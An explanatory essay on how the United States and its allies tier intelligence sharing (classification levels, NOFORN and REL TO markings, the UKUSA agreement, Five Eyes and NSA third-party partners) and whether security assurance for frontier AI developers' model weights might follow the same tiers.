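# Tiers of trust among allied states, and whether security assurance for frontier AI developers would follow them

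## How one state decides what another may see

States share some of their military and intelligence secrets with other states, but not equally. The United States shares the most with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence arrangement. It shares less with the other members of NATO, still less with non-members that cooperate with NATO, and very little with rivals. A tier is a group of states, or of organisations within them, that receives the same kind and amount of information or access.

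Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now hold secrets that foreign spies would like to have. A government may want assurance that a developer in another country guards those secrets well. Whether states would give one another that assurance, and whether it would follow the existing tiers of trust, depends on what those tiers are based on. Most of the rules below are American because the United States is central to these arrangements and has published many of its rules.

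### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

American officials classify information by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels: Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for lesser damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which applies. The level does not specify who may read the document.

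To read the document, a person has to meet three conditions. An agency head or their delegate must have found the person eligible for access, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University, ties need-to-know to performing or assisting in a lawful and authorised government function. An analyst of North Korean missiles with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not entitled to read Top Secret reports about agents in Moscow.

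These rules apply to people inside one government and don't settle whether a foreigner may see anything. A French colonel may hold France's highest clearance and need an American report to do the job. But France made the judgement behind that clearance, and a colonel who reads the report will presumably tell the French government what was in it. American officials therefore have to assess France as well as the colonel. Their rules ordinarily forbid anyone to give classified information to foreign officials, and doing so may be espionage. *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) points out, however, that the US government sometimes permits it, even for states that are not allies.

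### Passing a secret to another state

Permission comes in two strengths. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, separates disclosure from release. Disclosure shows or tells a foreign recipient something without leaving a copy. Release lets the recipient keep one. A minister who reads a report at the American embassy and hands it back has had a disclosure; if the ministry files the report, that was a release. The difference matters because a copy can go astray years later, in the hands of officials whom nobody had in mind at the time. (Older military documents are looser with the word. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) uses "disclosure"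 for conveying classified information in any manner.)

The head of the agency that produced a piece of intelligence, or an officer the head has appointed, decides whether a foreign government may see it, and the Director of National Intelligence settles disputes. A separate National Disclosure Policy covers military information. It sets the highest classification level that officials may disclose on their own authority, and a committee considers requests to go higher. Each request must name the recipient government, the classification level and which of eight categories the information belongs to. The categories include training, equipment already in service, research, production methods and military intelligence. Access therefore depends on the kind of information as well as the country, so a government that has bought an American missile may get the classified data it needs to maintain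 the missile but nothing on how to manufacture one.

According to DSCU, access is potentially available if the United States has an interest in giving it and the recipient would provide adequate protection. A further review of security and foreign policy can still end in refusal.

Under originator control, whoever produced the information keeps a say in where it goes next. Inside the American government this works rather loosely, since Executive Order 13526 lets one agency pass another's document to a third agency unless the producer has marked it as needing permission. The version that applies between states, the third-party rule, is stricter. A state may not pass on what it received from another state without that state's consent.

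The text of such a rule seldom becomes public. The British campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued for records in 2017 and obtained the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain. In the letter reproduced in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the recipient promises not to release information to a third government without approval, to give it substantially the same protection as the giver does, to use it only for the stated purpose, and to respect private rights in it such as patents and trade secrets. The rule also binds the United States, the strongest partner. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* bars American agencies from passing on another government's intelligence without its consent. Some governments even count their own oversight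 bodies as third parties, so those bodies need a foreign service's permission to read the intelligence it has shared.

The rule affected a war in March 2025, when the United States (state A), which had long supplied intelligence to Britain (state B), stopped supplying it to Ukraine (state C). Britain kept sending Ukraine intelligence and analysis but would not simply hand over American material, according to Ukrinform's *UK to continue sharing intelligence with Ukraine*, which cited a Guardian report. Washington had formally blocked its allies from passing American intelligence on, but two officials quoted in New Kontinent's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* thought that recipients with assets inside Ukraine would probably keep passing it on. State A has no sure way of catching a breach, so it depends on B's wish to keep receiving intelligence.

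### Three meanings of trust

Officials are referring to this dependence when they say that intelligence sharing runs on trust. Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens (2022) complain in *The Social Ties that Bind* that scholars of the field constantly use the word but seldom define it. In their account, a service trusts a partner that looks capable, honest and well disposed. To understand why a state loses access, it is more useful to ask what the giver expects of the recipient: that it can protect the secret, will not use it against the giver, and will give something in return. American criteria include all three expectations.

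A recipient must have what ODNI calls the "capability and intent" to protect the material about as well as the United States does. Under the Department of Defense directive, officials judge intent partly by whether a government has negotiated a security agreement, and capability by embassy and CIA assessments, visits by survey teams and the past record. An official who asks for an exception may not justify it merely by saying that earlier secrets have not leaked. Partners doubted the capability of the United Nations, whose reputation for poor information security discouraged them from sharing with its mission in Mali, as Tuinier and colleagues recount. A government whose capability is not in question can still fail on intent. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Donald Trump had told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador highly classified information that a partner had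 supplied (Atlantic Council, *Trump Shared Secrets with Russia. Here's Why It Matters*, 2017).

A recipient can also keep a secret and still do harm with it. The American criteria therefore include whether the recipient is likely to use the intelligence unlawfully or in a way that damages American interests. The obvious fear is that a partner will learn a weapon's weak points from its maker and later fight the maker, or sell that knowledge to someone who will. Less dramatic misuse can also damage a relationship. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar, in which no secret leaked. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about Arar that later reached the United States. American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his captors tortured him.

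Under the Department of Defense directive, the United States should receive benefits at least equal in value to what it discloses. These benefits can be something other than information. *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* (DeVine, 2019), a study for the US Congress, lists bases and sites for listening equipment among the things partners provide. Tuinier and colleagues find that many, perhaps most, arrangements are lopsided, with one side giving now in the hope of getting something later. A partner can give nothing back for years before anyone calls it a breach.

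The remedy depends on which expectation failed. A government whose ministries leak secrets can buy better safes and invite inspectors. Better safes don't help if a government's aims have turned against those of the state sharing secrets with it. A government that has only stopped contributing can start again.

A state can get access without being trusted in these senses, and can be refused it even when it is trusted. ODNI allows release to a recipient whose safeguards are probably inadequate, so long as the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. Control can also substitute for trust. In the interview *Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh says the United States feared that West Germany's intelligence service was leaking to the Eastern bloc. He says the United States paid for most of the service's work, placed its own people on the staff, watched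 closely and could threaten to withdraw. A state may also cut off a partner that has failed in none of these ways. Just Security's *What Just Happened* observes that American governments usually stop sharing intelligence because a partner has protected it poorly or misused it, whereas the pause of March 2025 looked like an attempt to push Ukraine into negotiations.

### What an AI developer has to protect

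A frontier AI developer's most concentrated secret is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy.

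Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but what its staff know about training a good model is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and their own memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study counts 44 attack routes in nine categories and proposes five levels of security, each matched to a more capable class of attacker.

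A customer can also have access to the running model, sending it questions and receiving answers without holding the weights. Such access resembles disclosure, while handing over the weights resembles release. Access still needs safeguards, because a user can put a capable model to harmful use or collect its answers in bulk to train an imitation. But the developer can cut off a user's access, while it cannot recall weights that have been copied.

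Other states have a stake in the security of American AI developers because a theft could harm them too. A hostile service that copied an American developer's weights could use the model against British networks as readily as American ones. According to RAND, stolen methods could erode a technological lead and in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. Britain would bear part of that harm despite having had no role in the security. It may not be satisfied with the companies' own promises, since another RAND study, on how governments might regulate the security of AI developers, finds that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice call the adequacy of self-regulation into question. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft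 by adversaries, but an ally cannot tell from the order whether the servers are secure.

### Assurance without sharing

An ally can assess how well model weights are protected from evidence about their security, without seeing the weights themselves. Military practice already has a modest version of this. Before American officials disclose classified military information to foreign nationals, the Department of Defense directive requires a "security assurance" from the foreign government. This is a written confirmation that the people concerned hold the right clearance and will follow American security requirements. For an industrial site, the confirmation should also cover how well the site can store classified material.

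When one state shares secrets with another, the would-be recipient must first give assurance that it will protect them. Security assurance for AI developers would run in the other direction. The developer's home state would offer another state evidence, or a binding statement, that the developer protects its weights and secrets, even though the other state might never receive them.

Assuring an ally that a developer is secure seems to require less trust than sharing secrets with that ally, but how much less depends on the evidence provided. A signed statement reveals little but also proves little. A test report or a visit by foreign experts would prove more, but would also reveal how the defences work and where they are weak, which would help a thief. The expectations that govern sharing therefore apply here too, on a smaller scale. The developer's government has to ask whether the other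 state can keep the test report safe, whether its spies will use the report to break in, and whether it will open its own developers to the same scrutiny.

How allies have shared secrets bears on two questions. The first is whether states would assure one another about the security of their AI developers in similar tiers, or would extend assurance to less trusted states because it reveals less. The second is why such arrangements seldom include rivals, even though rivals also have reason to fear what others might do with a stolen model.

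## The American markings that say which countries may receive a document

An American official who has decided which governments may see a document has to record the decision on the document itself, so that an officer who opens it later in another agency can tell whether a British colleague may read it. The official does this with a short marking at the top and bottom of each page. SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR means that the page is classified Secret and Britain may have it, while SECRET//NOFORN means that the page is also Secret but no foreigner may have it.

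Officials who write intelligence reports also put an abbreviated marking in front of each paragraph, because one report often draws on sources that may be shared with different sets of countries. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) sets out the spelling, order and meaning of the markings in about 200 pages. ODNI released that edition in July 2021 under the Freedom of Information Act, and no later one appears to be public. American officials probably work from a newer text, since the directive behind the manual, ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), requires a review at least once a year. Durso (2019) requested the current edition under the manual's older name, *CAPCO Register and Manual*, in a public records request filed when the newest edition online seemed to date from 2013. ODNI later replied that about 520 cases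 were ahead in the queue.

### Four markings for foreign readers

NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", is the strictest of the four markings in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Nobody may show or give NOFORN information to a foreign government, organisation or person without the consent of the agency that produced it, known as the originator. Originators do sometimes consent. A staff newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, refers readers to a separate policy on giving NOFORN material to staff from Five Eyes services who work inside the agency.

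REL TO means "authorized for release to" and is followed by a list of countries or groups that the originator has approved. The list may be based on a standing agreement or on a decision about that one document. A country that isn't on the list can't receive the document, just as it couldn't receive one marked NOFORN, and any further release abroad needs the originator's permission.

RELIDO stands for "releasable by information disclosure official". An originator who uses this marking allows a senior disclosure official to approve a foreign recipient without consulting the originator. The marking alone doesn't authorize release to anyone. ODNI strongly encourages its use because it speeds up decisions.

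The DISPLAY ONLY marking, also followed by a list of countries, permits disclosure but not release, so the document stays under American control. The manual's training examples use Afghanistan and Iraq.

An originator can combine some of these markings. A report might carry a REL TO list that lets Britain keep a copy and a DISPLAY ONLY list that lets Iraqi officers look at it, while no other state gets access. An originator can't combine NOFORN with any of the others.

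### Country codes and group codes

The lists use three-letter codes for countries, such as AUS, GBR and JPN, and mostly four-letter codes for groups. In a REL TO list, USA always comes first, and at least one foreign country or group must follow it. A DISPLAY ONLY list names only the foreign recipients. FVEY covers the United States and its four Five Eyes partners. ACGU, or "Four Eyes", leaves out New Zealand, which lost some American intelligence in the 1980s after a dispute over nuclear ships. TEYE, or "Three Eyes", also leaves out Canada. The NATO code covers the alliance's members, and NATO also has its own markings.

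The longer list of groups is much less orderly than the tiers described so far. ODNI's *Tetragraph Taxonomy for ISMCAT* (2022), the latest public version according to ODNI's *CVE Encoding Specification for ISM Country Codes and Tetragraphs*, contains 43 current codes, many of which cover states that cooperate for a single purpose. One covers the United States and six Gulf monarchies, which work together against terrorist financing. Another covers the partners of the American command in the Pacific, including Japan, South Korea, France and the Philippines. Others cover coalitions that share intelligence on Russia and on North Korea, though their members are withheld from the public list.

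Access depends on a document's subject as well as the general level of trust, and a few codes even include rivals. The one for the Nuclear Suppliers' Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, includes China and Russia. The one for the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, includes Russia and Belarus. The existence of a code doesn't prove that much information is shared under it, but it does let an American official mark a document for a group with Chinese or Russian members, presumably when the document concerns work those states do with the United States.

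### When a document carries no marking

Analysts writing new reports often reuse paragraphs from older documents, and those paragraphs may have no release marking. ODNI's directive requires one on finished classified analysis that an agency sends outside the agency, but older analysis and much other intelligence lack one, so analysts need a default for unmarked material.

By default, the analyst marks a paragraph RELIDO if an agency produced it on or after June 28, 2010, and it carries no other restriction. If it does carry another restriction, such as a marking for nuclear weapons information or a company's trade secrets, the analyst marks it NOFORN. (A codeword showing that the information came from intercepted communications doesn't count as a restriction.) A classified paragraph from before that date becomes NOFORN whether or not it carries other restrictions. An unmarked paragraph from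 a foreign government also becomes NOFORN, which fits the third-party rule. Any other guidance from the originator overrides these defaults.

The same date matters inside the American government. Under ODNI's directive, one agency can generally pass on another's intelligence without the originator's approval only if the material dates from June 28, 2010, or later. Older material usually requires that approval. The newer defaults are looser, but even a RELIDO marking does not by itself authorize release abroad. It allows a disclosure official to decide an ally's request for the paragraph, whereas a request for a NOFORN paragraph goes back to the agency that produced it.

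Before 2010 the default also depended on which part of the government had the report. The NSA calls the other four Five Eyes members Second Parties and its remaining foreign partners Third Parties. According to NSA's *The Basics of 'REL TO'* (2006), a staff newsletter that Edward Snowden leaked, unmarked intelligence from intercepts could go to Second Parties automatically, but to Third Parties only with explicit approval. Other unmarked classified material, such as satellite imagery, could not go to any foreign partner without explicit approval.

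The Department of Defense treated all classified material as NOFORN unless it carried a REL TO list. NSA's *New Release Caveat on the Way* (2005) describes how the two defaults conflicted. The NSA would issue a report based on intercepts, along with a less sensitive version for people without the special clearance for intercepts, and it intended both for the same countries. But once somebody detached the less sensitive version, the Defense Department's rule made it NOFORN, so Britain could have the original report but not the less sensitive version.

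The obvious fix was to list the permitted countries on the plainer version. The NSA had tried several times to find a way to do this but failed, because the lists would have revealed its foreign relationships. It hoped RELIDO would solve the problem by letting an official approve a release without listing any partners on the report. Some of the old pattern may still survive. In *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, Byman (2025) cites a Five Eyes official who said that sharing often works better at Top Secret than at Secret because of the long history of sharing intercepts.

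### How paragraphs combine into one marking

People usually pass on a report whole, so it needs one marking that is safe for every paragraph in it. Its classification level is normally the highest level among the paragraphs. Its foreign audience is the set of countries that may receive all of them. If L₁ is the set of countries that may receive paragraph 1, L₂ the set for paragraph 2, and so on, the whole report may go to

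L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

which is the intersection of the lists. If no foreign country remains, the report is NOFORN.

Suppose a report has two paragraphs, the first marked REL TO USA, FVEY and the second REL TO USA, AUS, GBR, JPN. The first may go to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the second to Australia, Britain and Japan. Only Australia and Britain may receive both, so the report as a whole is marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR. Canada, New Zealand and Japan may not receive the report, even though each may receive one of its paragraphs.

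If a third paragraph is marked REL TO USA, NATO, the combined marking under the 2016 manual is NOFORN rather than REL TO USA, GBR, even though Britain belongs to NATO and may see all three paragraphs. Officials use the manual's table of combinations to find the codes that the lists have in common, and they may break only FVEY, ACGU and TEYE into their member countries. NATO therefore counts as a single entry, and it isn't on the other two lists. One of the manual's examples supports this reading. It combines a paragraph for FVEY with one for ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and marks the result NOFORN, even though Britain had sent troops to that force.

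ODNI has since fixed this for NATO. The 2022 list notes whether officials may break each current group code into countries when they combine markings, and it says they may do so for NATO. The combined marking for the same three paragraphs should therefore now be REL TO USA, GBR. The problem remains for other groups, such as KFOR, the code for the peacekeeping force in Kosovo. Its members are withheld from the public list, and officials may not break the code up.

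| Paragraphs in the report | Overall marking under the 2016 manual | Overall marking with the 2022 group codes |
|---|---|---|
| FVEY + (AUS, GBR, JPN) | REL TO USA, AUS, GBR | REL TO USA, AUS, GBR |
| FVEY + (AUS, GBR, JPN) + NATO | NOFORN | REL TO USA, GBR |
| FVEY + (AUS, GBR, JPN) + KFOR | NOFORN | NOFORN |

Mixing types of marking also leads to NOFORN. If Australia may have one paragraph of a report and another is marked RELIDO, the whole report is NOFORN unless a disclosure official approves the RELIDO paragraph for Australia. In another of the manual's examples, a report that could otherwise go to the Five Eyes is NOFORN because a single paragraph is unmarked.

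ODNI's *Rollup Guidance for ISM* supplies code that works out a document's overall marking, and ODNI's directive requires intelligence networks to reject documents with incorrect markings. This makes the system consistent, but the results are not always what commanders want. A foreign intelligence officer complained to Byman that a four-star general can order everything released and "some guy in tennis shoes" in another office will still stop it over a missing label.

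Each paragraph of a report keeps its own marking, so even when the whole report is marked NOFORN, an analyst can copy the paragraphs that Britain may have into a new report for Britain. In its directive, ODNI tells originators to make this easier by keeping the substance apart from details about sources and methods. But someone still has to find the time to prepare the new report. If American intelligence officers wrote an assessment of an AI developer's defences, a single NOFORN paragraph on how Chinese hackers might reach the servers would keep the whole assessment from Britain until someone prepared a version without it.

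### Do officials use NOFORN too much?

Under ODNI's rules, officials should use the least restrictive appropriate marking. The Department of Defense likewise tells staff, in a 2012 manual, to restrict distribution "only where clearly warranted". Many people who work with the system think practice differs, but nobody appears to have published the share of NOFORN documents that could safely have gone to allies. The existing figures show how many marking decisions officials make, but not how many they get wrong. For example, an article from ALSSA, an American military centre for joint tactics, reports that about four million people with clearances produced fifty million classified documents in 2017.

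Byman provides the best evidence on how officials make those decisions, drawn from more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts in the United States and allied countries. Interviewees said that an official who releases too much risks punishment and, in rare cases, prosecution, while one who releases too little risks almost nothing. In the Defense Department, the person deciding is often an analyst who has little training in disclosure and many other duties, and who can safely choose NOFORN when short of time.

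Some uses of the NOFORN label are hard to defend. One foreign intelligence official told Byman that information their own service had given to the Five Eyes was later labeled NOFORN. Another had seen the label on unclassified information. The second case is easier to defend, because some unclassified information is sensitive. A training guide from DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, shows NOFORN on unclassified material about naval nuclear propulsion.

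Reforms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, added another obstacle by bringing American agencies together in joint centres so that they would share more with one another. A single agency might once have let a cleared foreign officer read a report, but now every agency in the centre has a say and the strictest one prevails. In effect, the intersection rule applies to agencies as it does to paragraphs.

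These interviews can't show how common the problem is. Byman asked mainly about what goes wrong, and allied officials naturally want more American intelligence than they get. Most of them also praised the sharing they do get. But their complaints match what American investigators found. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Defense Department's inspector general reported in July 2011 that some tactical intelligence was no longer useful on the battlefield by the time officials had authorised its release to coalition forces in Afghanistan.

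Other accounts also describe delays. A writer in Lawfare recalls a joint operation in 2016 in which classification kept reports on local insurgents from allied forces for too long, causing setbacks. The reports came from open sources, which makes the delay harder to justify, though this is one person's recollection of one operation. Stars and Stripes (2023), a newspaper for the American armed forces, describes a study by a nonpartisan research group which found that excessive classification can hamper combat operations and has hindered work with allies on space security. Official guidance gives agencies seven working days to answer a request for release. An American official told Byman that in practice it "can be a day, it can be a month", depending partly on how many agencies have to agree.

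The markings also harm allies' planning, though more slowly. Long-term assessments are often NOFORN, so an ally may receive plenty of intelligence once a crisis begins but very little in the years when it is deciding which ships to buy. An allied officer said that cooperation was good during the operation against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea but had been lacking before it. How much an ally misses depends on what it can collect for itself. Byman cites a 2016 estimate that South Korea got 85 percent of its intercepts and imagery of North Korea from the United States, so if an American official withholds a satellite image, South Korea will often have no other.

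### The case for strict defaults

The argument for starting from NOFORN is that marking a report too strictly is easier to correct than releasing it too widely. An official can loosen a marking the next week, with some delay in sharing the report, but can't take back a report that has already been released. A leak may get an informant killed or ruin a collection system that cost billions of dollars. The agency that produced the report usually knows best what is at stake, so it makes sense to require its approval before anyone shares the report with another country.

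The argument has also grown stronger as the main adversaries have changed. Al-Qaeda had little chance of placing a spy inside an allied intelligence service, but Russia and China constantly try to and sometimes succeed. Poland has discovered numerous Russian penetrations of its security services since the Cold War, and one foreign official told Byman that their service would hesitate to share with the Philippines because of Chinese penetration there. Large groups are the hardest case, since a secret shared with every member is only as safe as it is with the weakest one. Byman quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, who holds that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of what a group exchanges.

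This is a good reason to make somebody decide before a sensitive report goes abroad, but a weaker reason to put NOFORN on a report that reveals no delicate source and would do little harm if leaked. Byman accepts that more sharing will bring more leaks but thinks the present caution probably harms the United States more, although nobody can measure what allies would have done with intelligence they never received. Byman wants officials to use NOFORN less often with allies outside the Five Eyes, and to build trust on low-risk subjects such as climate security before moving on to riskier ones.

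An article from the Atlantic Council proposes making release to the Five Eyes the normal practice and NOFORN a rare choice for reports that rest on a single source. That would help Canada but not Poland or South Korea, and it would widen the gap between the Five Eyes and everyone else. The NSA's marking tool for e-mail already had a Five Eyes default in 2006. Japan recently gained a smaller advantage when a drop-down menu on the American military's Secret-level network added a quick option for marking information as releasable to Japan.

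## The Five Eyes and the NSA's outer partners

The Atlantic Council article proposes making release to the Five Eyes the normal practice. This would extend a rule that Britain and the United States have applied since 1946 to communications intelligence, which is what an agency learns by intercepting other people's messages and, where necessary, breaking their codes. Under that rule, an American official needs a reason to withhold the intelligence, whereas most other secrets are withheld unless the official has a reason to release them.

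### The agreement of 1946

American and British codebreakers began working together in 1941. In September 1945 President Harry Truman authorised the army and navy to continue the collaboration, and to extend, change or end it as American interests required. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes Truman's memorandum, which became public through the same lawsuit as the General Security Agreement of 1961. By November 1 the two sides had agreed on a draft, the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (ANCIB, 1945). ANCIB, the joint board of the American army and navy, approved the draft, and the two sides signed the agreement on March 5, 1946. It later became known as the UKUSA agreement.

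The draft already contains the main rule. Each side gives the other the products of its work on foreign communications, from raw intercepts and captured equipment to decrypted and translated messages. This exchange is "unrestricted on all work undertaken" apart from specific exceptions. Almost the same words appear in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, prepared in 1955 and 1956. Under an appendix, each side supplies its intercepts and results "continuously, currently, and without request".

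The exceptions are narrower for products than for methods. A party needs the other's agreement to withhold a product, but it can withhold a method by notifying the other and describing the method well enough to convey why it matters. So if the NSA broke a Soviet cipher, it had to give GCHQ the decrypted messages unless GCHQ agreed otherwise, but it could keep the technique to itself after telling GCHQ roughly what it had.

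The revision changed little. The officials who drafted it wanted to update old details and take account of the NSA, which hadn't existed in 1946. They preferred to amend the agreement rather than negotiate a new one. They reworded the opening so that it committed the two countries as a whole and not only the organisations on their intelligence boards. A 1985 NSA review of the relationship found that the basic text had needed no changes except to a few proper nouns.

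The agreement is narrower than its reputation in two respects. First, it covers only communications intelligence and some supporting material, so a report from a human agent in Moscow falls outside it. (Military secrets had a similar but separate rule. A 1950 policy statement in the State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* calls for "full and frank interchange" except in declared fields.) Second, the revised text has no plain promise that the parties won't spy on one another, although Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes such a deal. Its definition of foreign countries leaves out the United States and the Commonwealth, which puts their communications outside the exchange. NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), an extract from a draft directive, describes policies that let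 either country act alone against the other's citizens. Either party can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

Only Britain and the United States are parties to the agreement. It treats everyone else as a third party except the other members of the Commonwealth, which "will not be regarded as third parties". The Five Eyes originated in this exception.

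Kim and Perlin trace the special treatment of Canada, Australia and New Zealand to Appendix J of the revised agreement. The draft of November 1945 had already applied the rule to "the Dominions", the self-governing countries of the British Empire. The appendix restated the rule but, for the time being, counted only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborating Commonwealth countries. Britain would not begin arrangements with any other Commonwealth country without first asking for American views. Commonwealth membership alone was therefore not enough, since India, Pakistan and South Africa were also members in 1955.

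The intelligence authorities of the three countries first had to formally assure Britain that they would follow the agreement's rules on third parties, security and commercial use. They also had to accept without reservation the regulations for handling signals intelligence, and Britain would continue to collaborate only if they kept to them. This is an early example of states giving binding security assurances as a condition of entry to a tier, but these states wanted to receive secrets, whereas a government vouching for its own AI developer might never receive any.

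At first, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got less than Britain and the United States gave each other. The two main partners would pass them only the technical material relevant to their tasks, and neither would hand over the other's material without consent. The American board could make arrangements with Australia or New Zealand only through its British counterpart or with British approval, but for Canada it only had to obtain British views first. The signals centre in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. The NSA dates the extension of the agreement to Canada to 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand to 1956. It now calls all four partners Second Parties, although Britain started with a much higher status than the other three.

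### The duty to consult about outsiders

Britain and the United States also each promised not to work with a third party on communications intelligence until the other had agreed that it was advisable. Once it had that agreement, a country could proceed as it liked and didn't have to reveal its channels, but it had to share the results.

This goes further than the third-party rule, since the United States needed British agreement even to trade its own intercepts with a country such as Sweden. If Britain didn't object, it would receive whatever the Swedes supplied.

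Sweden became a partner in this way. According to an internal NSA paper (NSA, 2013), the relationship began in 1954 under the UKUSA agreement, with GCHQ taking the lead on communications and the NSA on other electronic signals, such as radar. The three agencies ended that division in April 2004, and since then the NSA has dealt with Sweden directly on both.

### What the inner partners still withhold

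In 1993 the NSA's operations staff tried to work out what the agency was giving Britain. According to Kim and Perlin, the staff found no document that described the exchange in enough detail, and concluded that listing everything shared would take too many working hours. They proposed instead to list what was not shared, what the NSA might have to withdraw over the next five to eight years, and what it ought to add. An agency would be unlikely to have this problem with a partner outside the inner tier.

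The exchange did have exceptions, however. In 1997 the NSA prepared a paper for President Bill Clinton, who was about to meet the British prime minister, Tony Blair. The paper described the exchange as unrestricted except for excluded areas and gave "U.S. ONLY" information as an example, followed by words that censors blacked out.

Exceptions to sharing are hard to maintain when the partner's staff work in the same offices. The NSA and GCHQ place many employees with each other as "integrees", who work under the host agency's direction. Liaison officers, by contrast, represent their own agency. In an undated assessment, an NSA liaison officer complained that GCHQ had begun using integrees as representatives and even as lobbyists. A GCHQ official had pushed hard to get an integree into a particular NSA post, and the NSA refused because the post would have given GCHQ insight into sensitive operations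 that the two did not share. In another case, a strategically placed person from GCHQ had drafted a memorandum committing the NSA to help GCHQ. The liaison officer declined to judge whether the help was justified but found the situation disturbing.

The NSA's rules for integrees address this risk. Under the policy described in the NSA's *What's the Policy on Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?* (2006), an integree may not administer the agency's computer systems, and may not take a post that routinely requires NOFORN material unless every originator approves. A Canadian integree who needs a report marked for the United States and Britain must also wait for the originator's approval. Supervisors record each such release so that the NSA can assess the damage if something goes wrong. The paperwork is burdensome on purpose, "so that release is not done lightly".

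Databases have a similar filter. Under a directive that the NSA revised in 2015, a database open to a Five Eyes partner should contain only information marked as releasable to that partner, or should be able to hide the rest. Kim and Perlin point out that when nobody has yet evaluated a large set of raw data, it isn't clear how the NSA separates what partners may see from the rest. A policy revised in 2016 bars partners from American-only encryption keys and from the materials that protect communications about nuclear weapons.

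The inner tier also consists mainly of signals agencies. NSA's *Up For Consideration* (2006) notes that the agency's network ran at the Five Eyes level, while the standard network for the rest of American intelligence ran at NOFORN. A British officer could therefore be given access to the NSA's network but not to the standard one.

### What the NSA trades with its Third Parties

The NSA had 33 Third Parties in 2013, including Germany, Japan, Ethiopia and Tunisia. Each relationship rests on a bilateral agreement, with no presumption that everything will be exchanged. Before 2006 no Third Party employee had worked as an integree in the NSA's offices, but that year the agency became willing to consider proposals for such placements.

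In NSA's *What Are We After with Our Third Party Relationships?* (2009), an official from the agency's foreign affairs staff explains how the agency chooses these partners. The NSA begins with what the United States needs to know. If the need is brief, it may work through the CIA's officers in the country, because a formal relationship takes considerable resources and requires approval from the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA sets up a formal relationship when the exchange becomes large or complicated, or when warnings must be passed on quickly. Partners usually offer their location, languages and knowledge of their region, and want American technology and global reach in return.

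Norway has been one of the most productive of these partners. Its collaboration with the NSA became formal in 1954. According to an NSA paper on the relationship (NSA, 2013), the agency gave Norway daily counterterrorism reports at the Top Secret level, technical data and expertise, and daily support to protect Norwegian troops in Afghanistan. Norway gave the NSA analysis of Afghan targets and reports on Russian civilian targets, especially energy policy. It also supplied about a fifth of all the signals the NSA collected from foreign space systems. The NSA's desk officer reported no problems with the partner "at this time".

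Germany's arrangement involved more equipment. The NSA's paper on Germany (2013) says the agency supplied a significant amount of hardware and software, which Germany paid for, to help Germany's foreign intelligence service intercept satellite communications on its own. In return, the NSA got access to some of those communications, and the Germans translated intercepts from Igbo, a Nigerian language. Privacy law had limited some joint operations. The German service worked to persuade its government to interpret the law more loosely, and the government changed its interpretation to make sharing with foreign partners easier.

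The German paper, which discusses that lobbying, is marked NOFORN. The Norwegian paper is marked releasable only to Norway, so under that marking a British officer could not read it. A state in the outer tier can therefore receive a document that is closed to the inner tier when the document concerns that state's own dealings with the United States.

Some Third Parties also exchange intelligence in groups. The best known is SIGINT Seniors Europe, or the Fourteen Eyes, which adds Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden to the Five Eyes. A coalition for Afghanistan began in 2009 with nine members, hence the name Nine Eyes, and grew to include the same fourteen countries. Each member covered an assigned subject and shared its reporting and metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) with the others. Norway produced about 53 percent of the coalition's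 reporting on Afghan government targets. Members of both groups share intelligence on agreed subjects, but membership, unlike that of the Five Eyes, gives a country no general right to the others' intercepts.

Trading in kind has limits even where both sides want more. The ACLU's summary of another country paper, NSA (2013), describes rapidly growing ties with Saudi Arabia and lists frequent Saudi requests for sensitive technology among the challenges. The official interviewed in 2009 said that trust takes years to build and can disappear very quickly. The official also said that the NSA might share an advanced technique with a proven partner that takes a political risk in return.

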